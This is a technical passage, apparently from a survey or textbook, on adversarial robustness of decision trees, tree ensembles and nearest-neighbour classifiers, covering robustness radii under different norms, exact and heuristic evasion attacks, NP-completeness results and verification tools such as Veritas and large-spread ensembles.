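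Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z. A unit is on when z is above zero and off when z is below zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's score is a linear function of the features, so the network divides the input space into flat-sided regions, each with a different linear formula. The score does not jump at the boundaries between regions. The label changes only where the score crosses zero, which can happen inside a region, whereas a tree's label can change only at the boundaries between its regions.

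The linear radius formula is exact for a ReLU network only if the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction stays inside the input's linear region. Suppose a small network has the score 2 max(0, x₁ − 0.4) + max(0, x₂ − 0.2) − 0.3. At (0.42, 0.70) the score is 0.24 and the local weights are 2 and 1, so the formula gives an L∞ radius of 0.24 / 3 = 0.08. But the first unit switches off once x₁ has fallen by 0.02, and lowering x₁ further has no effect, so the true radius is 0.20.

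Such switching is common in practice. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its adversarial example passed through many linear regions, more than a line in a random direction did. The boundary can still be nearly flat if neighbouring regions have similar formulas. Franceschi and colleagues found very little curvature in cross-sections of image classifiers' boundaries.

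### Trees and nearest neighbours as collections of polyhedra

A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 (1-NN) divides the input space into one cell per training case, containing the points closer to that case than to any other. Like a tree's leaf boxes, each cell has flat sides and a single label, so the region-based attack of Yang and colleagues works on both trees and 1-NN. They call a classifier (s, m)-decomposable if the input space can be divided into s convex polyhedra, each with a single label and defined by at most m linear constraints.

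| Classifier | Regions, at most | Constraints per region, at most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with L leaves and depth D | L | D | Depth 5: 32 regions, 5 constraints |
| 1-NN with n training cases | n | n − 1 | 2,000 cases: 2,000 regions, 1,999 constraints |
| k-NN with n training cases | n choose k | k(n − k) | k = 3, 2,000 cases: 1.3 billion regions, 5,991 constraints |
| T trees, each with L leaves and depth D | Lᵀ | D × T | 10 trees of depth 5: about 10¹⁵ regions, 50 constraints |

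An exact attack is practical for a single tree or 1-NN, but it soon becomes too slow for several trees or for k-NN with k greater than 1, because the number of possible regions is so large, even though many of them are empty. A linear model also divides the input space into regions with flat boundaries, in this case two regions separated by one linear constraint, whereas an RBF support vector machine has a curved boundary.

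The walls of nearest-neighbour cells are usually slanted. The wall between two neighbouring training cases a and b lies halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. The linear formula gives the distance from an input x in a's cell to this wall as

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖\*)

where the lengths in the numerator are L2 distances. Suppose the only training cases are a = (0.2, 0.2) with label A and b = (0.6, 0.5) with label B. The input (0.3, 0.3) then has a radius of 0.138 in L1, 0.110 in L2 and 0.079 in L∞. The L∞ attacker gains by moving both features, because both contribute to crossing the slanted wall.

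Nearest-neighbour boundaries depend on the distances between training cases, whereas the usual rules for growing a tree use only the order of the cases along each feature. With 1-NN, the distance from a training case to the boundary is at least half the distance to the nearest training case of another class, because any point within that half-distance is still closer to the first case than to any case of another class. Trees have no such guarantee, and J48's default rule can place a threshold exactly on a training case.

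This guarantee applies to the training cases and does not make 1-NN more robust on new inputs. In Yang and colleagues' exact L∞ measurements, the tree had a larger average radius than 1-NN on seven of nine datasets.

### A few large changes or many small ones

An attacker can reach any leaf of a decision tree by changing only the features tested on the path to it. Changing at most D features is therefore always enough to flip the label in a tree of depth D, provided that some leaf has a different label. The new values can stay within each feature's normal range, because at least one training case reached the leaf.

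With a decision tree of depth 5, changing at most five features is enough to give an input another label, whether the input has 20 features or 20,000. Fewer changes are often enough, because the input may already pass some of the tests on the path to another label, and a path may test the same feature twice. However, each change may have to be large.

A linear model with evenly spread weights has the opposite weakness. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a linear model's output. If the average absolute weight is 0.1 and the attacker changes every feature by 0.01, the score can move by 0.1 with 100 features and by 10 with 10,000. To keep ordinary inputs equally safe, their scores would have to grow in proportion to the number of features.

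In a single tree, small changes to different features do not add up. Changing 100 features by 0.01 each has no effect unless at least one of them crosses a threshold on the input's path.

Two simple classifiers illustrate the difference. Both take 100 features, each between 0 and 1. The first is linear and gives label A if the average of the features is at most 0.45, and B otherwise. The second is a tree with a single test, which gives A if feature 1 is at most 0.20, and B otherwise. Both give B to an input with every feature at 0.50.

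| Classifier | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 features | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Tree with one test | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The linear model has the larger radius in L0, L1 and L2, but the tree has the larger radius in L∞, so which model appears more robust depends on the norm measured. The L0 result also depends on the limited range of the features. If the features were unbounded, an attacker could lower a single feature enough to bring the average down, and the linear model's L0 radius would be 1, like the tree's.

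Kantchelian and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they trained boosted trees to withstand L0 attacks. The new model was harder to fool with L0 attacks than their original boosted trees, but easier to fool with L1, L2 and L∞ attacks.

The ranking of classifiers can change with the distance used, but it doesn't always. On the digit task, trees did worst under all four distances. Kantchelian and colleagues used this result to question the idea that adversarial examples arise because models are locally linear, since boosted trees are far from linear and were easier to fool than the neural network.

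### Does the lack of a gradient protect a tree?

Trees have no useful gradient, but in their work on robust trees, Chen and colleagues reject the belief that this makes trees more resistant to attack than neural networks.

The robustness radius does not depend on whether the score changes gradually or suddenly on the way to the boundary. Like a tree's output, a neural network's final label has no useful gradient, so an attacker follows the gradient of the score behind it. With a tree, the attacker can use the thresholds instead.

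The lack of a gradient affects which search methods work. Two very close inputs usually have exactly the same score, so comparing their scores doesn't show where the boundary is. Chen and colleagues observe that the distance to the boundary usually changes smoothly as an input moves, even though the prediction jumps, so an attacker can instead search for a direction that shortens this distance. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that random search guided by scores can also work well against XGBoost.

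An attacker with white-box access can even create a gradient. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace each threshold test with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that passes gradually from one outcome to the other. For a test "is x at most 0.50?", the smoothed answer could be

1 / (1 + exp(−(0.50 − x) / τ))

where τ, the temperature, sets how gradual the change is. With τ = 0.02, the answer is 0.88 at x = 0.46, 0.73 at x = 0.48 and 0.50 at the threshold, so standard gradient attacks have a slope to follow. With τ = 0.002, the smoothed test is closer to the real one but is almost flat at 0.46. The attacker therefore has to balance accuracy against a usable slope, and check the result on the original trees. Castiglione and colleagues found that the method exposed the vulnerability of tree ensembles at a manageable computing cost.

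A gradient attack that fails on a tree is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### Units and yes-or-no features

Changing the units of a feature has little effect on how a tree classifies, since the threshold changes with them. If amounts from $0 to $10,000 are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a test for payments of at most $5,000 becomes a test for at most 0.5. But scaling affects the measured radius. A payment of $5,400 is 0.04 above the scaled threshold. If the data also contained a payment of $100,000 and the scale were extended to include it, the $5,400 payment would be only 0.004 above the threshold. The attacker would still have to lower it by $400, and the L0 radius would still be 1.

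With nearest neighbours and RBF support vector machines, scaling affects the boundary as well as the measurement, because these classifiers use distances between inputs. Scaling also affects the boundary of regularised linear models, since rescaling a feature changes the size of the weight it needs and therefore the penalty. A comparison between trees and these classifiers can thus depend on how the features were scaled before training.

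Yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and 0, make L∞ useless and remove most of the differences between the other distances. L1 equals L0, and L2 is the square root of L0. Because of the square root, L0 and L2 distances averaged over many inputs can still rank two classifiers differently.

An attack that treats yes-or-no features as continuous can also give misleading results. Tree software generally puts the threshold for such a feature at 0.5, so the attack may count a change from 0 to 0.51 as a success. A word is either in an email or absent from it, so a real attacker would have to change the feature from 0 to 1. The limit of D changes still applies when features can only be 0 or 1, so a spammer facing a tree of depth 5 that tests for words needs to add or remove at most five of them.

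### Glitches

A tree ensemble's output can jump at one threshold and jump back at another nearby. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this a glitch. Their example is an admissions model that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ in only one feature, with x between the other two. The output at x must be either higher than at both of the others or lower than at both. The magnitude of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer inputs:

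min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (distance from x⁻ to x⁺)

If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the glitch in the admissions model has a magnitude of 1 / 0.1 = 10.

Chandra and colleagues found a glitch in an XGBoost model for breast cancer. When all other features are fixed, the predicted likelihood of cancer falls sharply and then rises again within a tiny range of the feature that measures the shape of cell boundaries. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

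A glitch requires two thresholds on the same feature. Chandra and colleagues state that these must come from two different trees, but one tree is enough under their definition if a path tests the feature twice. For example, a tree has a glitch if it gives label B when 0.44 < x₁ ≤ 0.45 and label A otherwise.

Most small perturbations that change a label cross an ordinary boundary and do not involve a glitch. Chandra and colleagues searched around 2,200 test inputs for one ensemble and found 258 whose label could change under a perturbation of up to 0.004. For 35 of these inputs, the training data contained both labels within that distance, so a nearby boundary was to be expected. For 137, all the training examples within that distance had the same label, and for the other 86, there were no training examples that close. A search for glitches around the same number of inputs found only 34.

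Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, Chandra and colleagues' search tool usually handled ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half and found glitches in almost every model they examined.

Linear models cannot have glitches, because raising a feature always moves the score in the same direction. ReLU networks can, but there is a limit on how abrupt the glitches are. Their magnitude cannot exceed L/2, where L is the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the change in its input. L is finite for a ReLU network but not for a tree ensemble, because the ensemble's output jumps at thresholds. The closer two thresholds are, the more abrupt a glitch between them can be. If the label also changes at both thresholds, an input between them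 has a small robustness radius, because the nearer threshold is at most half the gap away.

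## What changes when many trees vote

When a random forest predicts by vote, its label changes only if enough trees change their votes. An attacker who crosses a threshold in one tree can change only that tree's vote, which is often not enough.

### A forest of three trees

A small forest has three trees with one test each. A tree votes for label A if its test is true and for B if it is false:

- Tree 1 tests whether x₁ ≤ 0.50.
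- Tree 2 tests whether x₁ ≤ 0.58.
- Tree 3 tests whether x₂ ≤ 0.30.

The point (0.46, 0.20) gets three votes for A. Taken alone, the trees have robustness radii of 0.04, 0.12 and 0.10 in L1, L2 and L∞. To change the forest's label to B, an attacker has to flip two votes:

| Votes flipped | Cheapest change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees 1 and 2 | raise x₁ by 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
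| Trees 1 and 3 | raise x₁ by 0.04 and x₂ by 0.10 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.108 | 0.10 |

Raising x₁ alone is the smallest change that flips the forest's prediction in L0 and L1, while raising both features is the smallest in L2 and L∞. Flipping trees 2 and 3 never takes a smaller change, because x₁ passes 0.50 on its way to 0.58 and flips tree 1 as well. The single tree in the earlier example gave this point a radius of only 0.04 in L1, L2 and L∞. In L0 the forest is no more robust than that tree, since changing one feature is still enough to flip the prediction.

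### When voting enlarges the radius

If every tree votes correctly before the attack, the forest's radius is at least the median of its trees' radii. The attacker has to flip more than half of the trees with one perturbation, and that perturbation must be at least as large as the radius of each tree it flips. In the example, the median is 0.10, which equals the forest's L∞ radius. A tree that already votes wrongly counts as having a radius of 0, so it lowers the median.

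Voting makes a minority of fragile trees harmless, but it helps little if most trees are fragile. If three trees have radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, the average is 0.11, but the forest's radius may be only 0.02.

A forest can also be more robust than its median tree, because fooling different trees can require incompatible changes to the input. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, give an example in which a feature has the value 11 and the attacker can move it by up to 2. One tree changes its vote if the value falls to 10, and another if it rises above 12. A third tree has its threshold at 17, which the attacker can't reach. The attacker can fool either of the first two trees but not both at once, so the majority vote doesn't change.

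Spreading the trees over different features makes a forest more robust under some distance measures only. Suppose five trees each test a different feature, and every threshold is 0.1 away from the input. Flipping three votes then requires a perturbation of 3 in L0, 0.3 in L1 and 0.17 in L2, but still only 0.1 in L∞.

The median guarantee applies when a forest counts votes. If the forest averages class proportions instead, changing one tree may be enough to change the label. For example, if three trees each give class A a probability of 0.6 and an attacker pushes one of them to 0, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the label changes from A to B. One tree can also change the label in a boosted ensemble, because a single leaf can hold a large score.

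### Trees with the same weak points

Voting adds almost no robustness when the trees split on the same feature at nearly the same threshold. If all three trees in the example tested x₁, with thresholds at 0.50, 0.505 and 0.51, the forest's radius would be 0.045, only slightly larger than its weakest tree's radius of 0.04.

Random forests offer each node only a random subset of features, which is meant to make the trees differ. But when Calzavara and colleagues searched ordinary random forests for well-separated trees, they could not find even two whose thresholds on shared features were far enough apart for the perturbations they considered. They attribute this to many trees reusing the same few important features and often learning the same thresholds.

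Their measurements also suggest that bigger forests are not reliably more robust. They compared forests of 25 trees of depth 4 with forests of 101 trees of depth 6, under the largest L∞ perturbation they tried on each dataset. On pictures of clothing, ordinary accuracy rose from 93% to 96% while robust accuracy fell from 60% to about 51%. Robust accuracy also fell on malware data, from 83% to 78%, but rose on web spam, from 78% to 81%. Since the larger forests also had deeper trees, the comparison can't separate the effects of more votes and smaller leaf boxes.

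Adversarial examples also tend to change the same few features. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, generated 10,000 adversarial examples each for a digit dataset and a spam dataset. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

There is some direct evidence that variety among trees helps. For each of six datasets, Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree they could find, then tested the adversarial examples on other trees that fitted the training data almost as well. Trees whose predictions differed more from those of the attacked tree tended to classify these examples better, with a rank correlation that was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four. They tested the trees separately rather than as a vote, but a vote can only help if the trees do not all fail on the same perturbation.

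### Why exact search becomes hard

The exact attack on a single tree checks each leaf once, but T trees with L leaves each have up to Lᵀ combinations of leaves to check.

Many of these combinations are impossible because their leaf boxes do not overlap. The three-tree example has 2³ = 8 combinations in total, but x₁ cannot be both at most 0.50 and above 0.58, which leaves six. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, built a tool called VoTE, hoping that few enough combinations would remain for a computer to list them all. The number that remains still grows quickly with the size of the ensemble.

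Checking a forest's robustness exactly is manageable when there are few features. Chen and colleagues show that, for T trees with L leaves each and d features, an exact check takes time of the order of Lᵀ or (2TL)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each, Lᵀ is about 10¹⁵⁰, while (2TL)ᵈ is about 41 million with two features and about 10¹¹⁴ with 30.

### The proof that the problem is NP-complete

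Kantchelian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score. Their proof translates the logic problem 3-SAT into this question.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The clause "a or not b or c" is false in one case only, when a is false, b is true and c is false. The translation works as follows:

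1. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables one after another.
3. The leaf at the end of the one path that makes the clause false gets the score −m, where m is the number of clauses. Every other leaf gets +1.
4. The ensemble adds up the scores of the m trees.

In a problem with 13 clauses, the tree for "a or not b or c" is:

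```
a > 0.5?  yes → +1
          no  → b > 0.5?  no  → +1
                          yes → c > 0.5?  yes → +1

no  → −13
```

If a choice of values makes all the clauses true, every tree contributes +1 and the total is m. If any clause is false, the total is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. The ensemble therefore has an input with a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast method for deciding whether any given tree ensemble has such an input would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking a proposed input takes only one pass through each tree, so the problem is in NP, which completes the proof.

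Plain votes can replace the large negative score. If m − 1 added trees always vote "no", then "yes" wins only if all m clause trees vote for it. The problem also remains hard when the attacker is limited to small perturbations, because an L∞ perturbation of 0.01 from an input with every feature at 0.5 can reach every combination of true and false.

NP-completeness does not establish how slow the best method must be, and worst-case hardness does not protect a typical forest. The proof uses ensembles built to encode logic puzzles, and Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles produced by ordinary training may be easy to evade. A real attacker also needs only a perturbation small enough to serve the purpose, not the smallest one.

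### Trees with a single test

The choice of distance affects how hard the search is, most clearly for ensembles of one-test trees. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows how to compute the exact L∞ robustness of such an ensemble. Under L∞, each feature can change by the full amount regardless of how much the others change. One can therefore find the value within reach that damages the score most for each feature separately, then add up the results.

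*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an easy method for L0 too. The method calculates the most damage each feature can do, sorts the features by that damage, and changes the most damaging ones first.

Under L1 and L2 the features share one budget, so moving one feature further leaves less for the others. Wang and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete by translating the knapsack problem into it. In that problem, the goal is to pack the items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Here each item is a threshold to cross, its weight is the amount of the budget that crossing it uses, and its value is the resulting drop in the score.

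| Model | L0 | L1 and L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | fast | fast | fast |
| Many one-test trees | fast | NP-complete | fast |
| Many deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Knapsack problems are often manageable in practice, and Wang and colleagues adapt a standard method for them. Their version rounds the budget to a grid of values and goes through the features one at a time, recording the lowest possible score for each amount of budget used. The rounding can only lower the computed radius, so the result is a guaranteed lower bound on the true radius.

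### The exact attack as an integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest perturbation by writing the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for such programs, so the attacker only has to describe the ensemble in that form.

They illustrate the method with one small tree. With its features renamed x₁ and x₂, it is:

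```
x₁ < 2?  yes → x₁ < 1?  yes → leaf 1, score −2
                        no  → leaf 2, score +1
         no  → x₂ < 1?  yes → leaf 3, score −1
                        no  → leaf 4, score +2
```

The input (0, 3) reaches leaf 1 and gets a negative score. The attacker wants a score of at least 0.

Each test gets a predicate variable, which is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false: p₁ for x₁ < 1, p₂ for x₁ < 2 and p₃ for x₂ < 1. Each leaf gets a leaf variable, l₁ to l₄, which is 1 for the leaf the altered input reaches and 0 for the rest. The constraints then describe the tree:

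| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ p₂ | A value below 1 is also below 2 |
| l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 | The input reaches exactly one leaf |
| l₁ + l₂ = p₂ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄) | The first test decides which half of the tree the leaf is in |
| l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ | The test x₁ < 1 decides between leaves 1 and 2 |
| l₃ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l₄ | The test x₂ < 1 decides between leaves 3 and 4 |
| −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 | The score is no longer negative |

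The objective is the size of the perturbation, written in terms of the predicate variables. For L2 the program minimises the squared distance:

4 − p₁ − 3p₂ + 4p₃

The objective is 0 for the original input, where p₁ = p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 makes p₁ zero and the objective 1. Raising x₁ to 2 also makes p₂ zero and brings the objective to 4. Lowering x₂ from 3 to just below 1 adds 4 to the objective. Both ways of raising x₁ give an acceptable score, so the solver returns the one with the smaller objective, which moves x₁ to 1 and reaches leaf 2.

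For L0 the objective is 1 − p₁ + p₃, which counts the changed features. For L∞ the program minimises an extra variable b, which must be at least as large as the change to each feature.

In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, and the last constraint adds up the scores from all the trees. The predicate variables link the trees. Trees that contain the same test share a variable, and if they test the same feature at different thresholds, constraints like p₁ ≤ p₂ rule out impossible combinations. The program is only about as large as the ensemble. Kantchelian and colleagues let the leaf variables take any value between 0 and 1, since the constraints force them to 0 or 1 anyway, which leaves the solver fewer choices to explore.

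The solver uses branch and bound. It fixes some variables, calculates the best result still possible, and abandons that branch if the result is worse than a solution it already has. If the solver finishes, the perturbation it returns is the smallest possible. But on a boosted ensemble that Kantchelian and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, it was still searching after a day.

### Changing one feature at a time

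Kantchelian and colleagues use coordinate descent as a faster attack that aims for a small L0 distance. Each step changes the single feature that moves the score furthest towards the other label, and the attack stops when the label changes.

Finding that feature by trial and error is slow, because every threshold in the ensemble adds another value to try and each trial means running all the trees. Symbolic prediction avoids this by sending an input with one unspecified change down each tree. It follows both branches wherever changing a single feature could switch the branch taken, and drops a path once it would require changing two features. At each leaf it reaches, it records which feature has to change, the range of values that leads there, and the effect on the score.

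For the three-tree forest and the point (0.46, 0.20), the records are:

- Tree 1 changes its vote if x₁ is above 0.50.
- Tree 2 changes its vote if x₁ is above 0.58.
- Tree 3 changes its vote if x₂ is above 0.30.

Raising x₁ above 0.58 flips two votes, while any other single change flips at most one. The attack therefore makes that change and succeeds in one step.

For an ensemble with N nodes in total, a step using symbolic prediction takes time on the order of N log N. A step by trial and error takes time roughly proportional to N times the number of trees, which is far more when there are thousands of trees. Symbolic prediction was fast enough for Kantchelian and colleagues to create over 11 million altered images for adversarial boosting, their method of training on such images.

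The method is weak because it evaluates only one feature change at a time. If a tree changes its vote only when x₁ and x₂ both rise, raising either alone has no effect, so the method has no basis for choosing either first.

### Changing one leaf at a time

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, avoid this problem by moving between leaves. Their attack starts from an input that already has the wrong label, however far away, and works back towards the original. It describes the current input by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. At each step it swaps one leaf for another in the same tree, choosing the swap that brings the input closest to the original. The label must stay wrong, and some input must reach every leaf on the new list. A single swap can change several features.

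In the three-tree forest, the attack might start at (0.70, 0.50), where the votes are B, B, B. The nearest point to (0.46, 0.20) with those votes is 0.12 away in L∞. Swapping tree 2's leaf gives B, A, B and a distance of 0.10, the smallest possible. But if the attack starts from an input with the votes B, B, A, it stays at 0.12, because no single swap both keeps the label and shortens the distance.

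The attack saves time by considering only trees whose boxes prevent the current point from moving closer to the original input, since changing a leaf in any other tree cannot bring it closer. On boosted trees for classifying ten digits, with 200 trees per digit, it took 0.237 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the integer program. Its L∞ perturbations were about twice the optimal size.

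Zhang and colleagues also compared different kinds of search step on the digit data, measuring perturbations in L2. Changing one feature at a time gave an average perturbation of 0.229 in 0.069 seconds, and their leaf swaps gave 0.108 in 0.105 seconds. Trying every leaf of every tree gave 0.081 but took 2.37 seconds. The feature-by-feature search got stuck early, and most of the improvement came from changing several features at once.

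### Proving that no adversarial example exists

An adversarial example may still exist after an attack fails. Verification proves that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label, which gives a lower bound on the robustness radius.

Chen and colleagues turn verification into a graph problem. Every leaf that an input could reach within the allowed perturbation becomes a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If a set has one leaf per tree and all its leaves are joined to each other, a single input can reach all of them. Checking pairs is enough because if every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all of them share a common region. To see why, take the range that starts last on each feature. Every other range overlaps it and so extends past its start, which means the values just beyond that start lie in all of the ranges.

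The simplest proof adds up the values of the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree, without checking whether a single input could reach all of those leaves. If the total doesn't change the label, the input is safe. But the total may include impossible combinations. In Calzavara and colleagues' example with thresholds at 10 and 12, this method would count both vulnerable trees as flipped, so it couldn't prove the input safe. Chen and colleagues therefore merge the trees in small groups, keep only the combinations that are possible within each group, and add up the worst case from every group. Merging more trees gives a tighter bound but takes longer, and the user can stop at any stage with a valid bound.

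They tested the method on boosted trees with L∞ perturbations:

| Data | Trees and depth | Average exact radius | Time per input | Average proven lower bound | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4, depth 6 | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 20, depth 5 | 0.049 | 0.061 s | 0.042 | 0.018 s |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 1,000, depth 4 | 0.057 | 23 s | 0.046 | 0.585 s |
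| Web spam | 100, depth 8 | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.404 s |
| Particle physics | 300, depth 8 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.29 s |

The exact figures come from the integer program. Its running time depends on more than the number of trees, since the 1,000 shallow trees took far less time than the 300 deeper ones. Letting the program's whole-number variables take fractions also gives a lower bound, but on the physics data this still took 50 minutes per input and proved a radius of only 0.00035.

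*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, a tool that searches the same graph more selectively. It builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. For each partial combination, it adds the scores of the leaves chosen so far to the highest score that each remaining tree could still contribute, and it always extends the combination with the highest total. Because this total never underestimates the final score, the first complete combination to reach the top has the maximum score. If time runs out earlier, the highest total is still an upper bound on the score. A variant that gives less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees finds complete combinations sooner, and these supply actual adversarial examples.

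To find a radius, Veritas repeats the search for different perturbation sizes. In the three-tree forest, an L∞ perturbation of 0.09 can flip only tree 1's vote, so the label is safe. A perturbation of 0.11 can flip the votes of trees 1 and 3, which changes the label. The radius therefore lies between 0.09 and 0.11, and further searches narrow the range.

Devos and colleagues ran 1,260 such searches on boosted trees for handwritten digits. In 99% of them, Veritas proved that its lower bound was the best possible. It reached the same bounds as Chen and colleagues' method faster in 98% of the individual calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

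### Attacking thousands of inputs

Measuring an ensemble's robustness means attacking many inputs, and earlier methods start from scratch on each one. Cascioli and colleagues use the fact that these attacks tend to change the same few features. They attack a few hundred inputs, note which features change most often, and let later attacks change only those. With the other features fixed, they can prune every branch that the input can no longer reach. On average they kept 19% of the features.

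The reduced search missed 6.4% of adversarial examples on average. When it finds nothing, or runs out of time, a "mixed" version falls back on the full search, so it keeps the full search's guarantee. Before any of these savings, the times for 10,000 inputs were:

| Data | Integer program, XGBoost | Integer program, random forest | Veritas, XGBoost | Veritas, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
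| Forest cover | 7.7 min | 5.6 h | 6.4 s | 1.1 min |
| Digits | 20 min | 2.7 h | 1.1 min | 3.7 min |
| Road safety | 10.3 min | 5.8 h | 10.4 s | 52.2 min |
| Particle detector (MiniBooNE) | 2.7 h | over 6 h | 3.7 min | 3.0 h |

The reduced search was 1.6 to 36 times faster than the full one, and the mixed version was up to about 7 times faster. On some random forests, the mixed version saved almost no time because it had to fall back so often.

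Random forests took longer to attack than XGBoost on all of these datasets, but this does not mean they are more robust. A longer search means the solver had to rule out more combinations, and the perturbation it finds may be just as small. The two tools also had different tasks, since the integer program looked for the nearest adversarial example and Veritas looked for any within a fixed distance.

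### Ensembles built for fast verification

Calzavara and colleagues train "large-spread" ensembles, which are easy to check, instead of improving the search. If the attacker can change a feature by at most k, any two thresholds on that feature in different trees must be more than 2k apart. An attacker who changes that feature can then cross thresholds in only one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and cannot interfere with each other.

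A program can then verify a majority vote by finding the smallest perturbation that flips each tree, sorting the trees by the size of that perturbation, and combining the smallest perturbations until they flip a majority of the trees. The sizes add up in L0 and L1, their squares add up in L2, and only the largest counts in L∞. The running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

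The three-tree forest shows why the gap is necessary. Its thresholds on x₁ are 0.08 apart, so it qualifies only for perturbations below 0.04. For larger perturbations, the calculation would add the changes needed for the two trees that flip most easily, giving an L1 radius of 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14. The true radius is 0.12, because moving x₁ by that much flips two trees.

To build such an ensemble, Calzavara and colleagues train an ordinary random forest with more trees than they need. They select trees that conflict as little as possible and push any remaining thresholds apart. For larger ensembles they also divide the features into groups and train some of the trees on each. The results for 101 trees of depth 6, under the largest L∞ perturbation for each dataset, were:

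| Data | Perturbation | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | about 51% | 89% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The result for digits is a range because SILVA, the verifier for ordinary forests, could not decide some inputs in time. Separating the thresholds helped a lot on the images, which fits the idea that shared thresholds weaken an ordinary forest. On web spam, it lowered accuracy by nine points and raised robust accuracy by one, a poor trade unless faster verification justifies the loss.

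On the digits, SILVA took 14,448 seconds, used up to 64 GB of memory and failed on 190 images. The new verifier, CARVE, took 129 seconds, used 0.03 GB and failed on none, although it was checking a forest designed for it.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the large-spread idea to boosted trees, whose leaves have different scores. For these ensembles, separating the thresholds does not make verification easy under every distance. The knapsack construction of Wang and colleagues gives each tree its own feature, so it meets the large-spread condition, but verification is still NP-complete under L1 and L2.

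A simpler design gives a guarantee against L0 attacks without any search. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, divide the features into 2b + 1 groups and train one tree on each. An attacker who changes b features can affect at most b trees, leaving a majority untouched. With b = 2, the attacker can affect at most two of the five trees. The guarantee covers the trees' votes, not the final label, so the attacker can still make the forest misclassify an input if one of the three untouched trees was already wrong. Each of the five trees also sees only a fifth of the features, so the data must contain many useful ones. To improve accuracy, the researchers repeat the procedure with new random groups and pool the trees.

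### What a proof covers

A robustness proof for one input gives no guarantee for a slightly different one. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues illustrate this in *Beyond Robustness* with a single tree and two sets of ten test points that lie close to each other. Accuracy is 90% on both sets, but robust accuracy is 70% on one and 40% on the other, because more of the second set's points fall near a boundary.

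They propose a stricter measure, resilience, which requires the classifier to label an input correctly under every allowed perturbation and to give a stable label to every input in a small neighbourhood around it. They use boxes to check these infinitely many inputs at once. If more than half of the trees give the same label throughout a box, the forest's label cannot change anywhere inside it.

Any box that passes this rule is safe, but some safe boxes fail it. With the thresholds at 10 and 12, two of the three trees each give both labels within the box from 9 to 13, so the rule cannot prove that the majority label stays the same throughout the box, even though it does.

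## Attacking trees through their outputs alone

A black-box attacker learns about a model by sending it inputs, or queries. ZOO and Square Attack use the scores the model returns, while HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, needs just the final label. Researchers designed all three for neural networks that classify images, and they do not work equally well on trees.

### ZOO: estimating the slope

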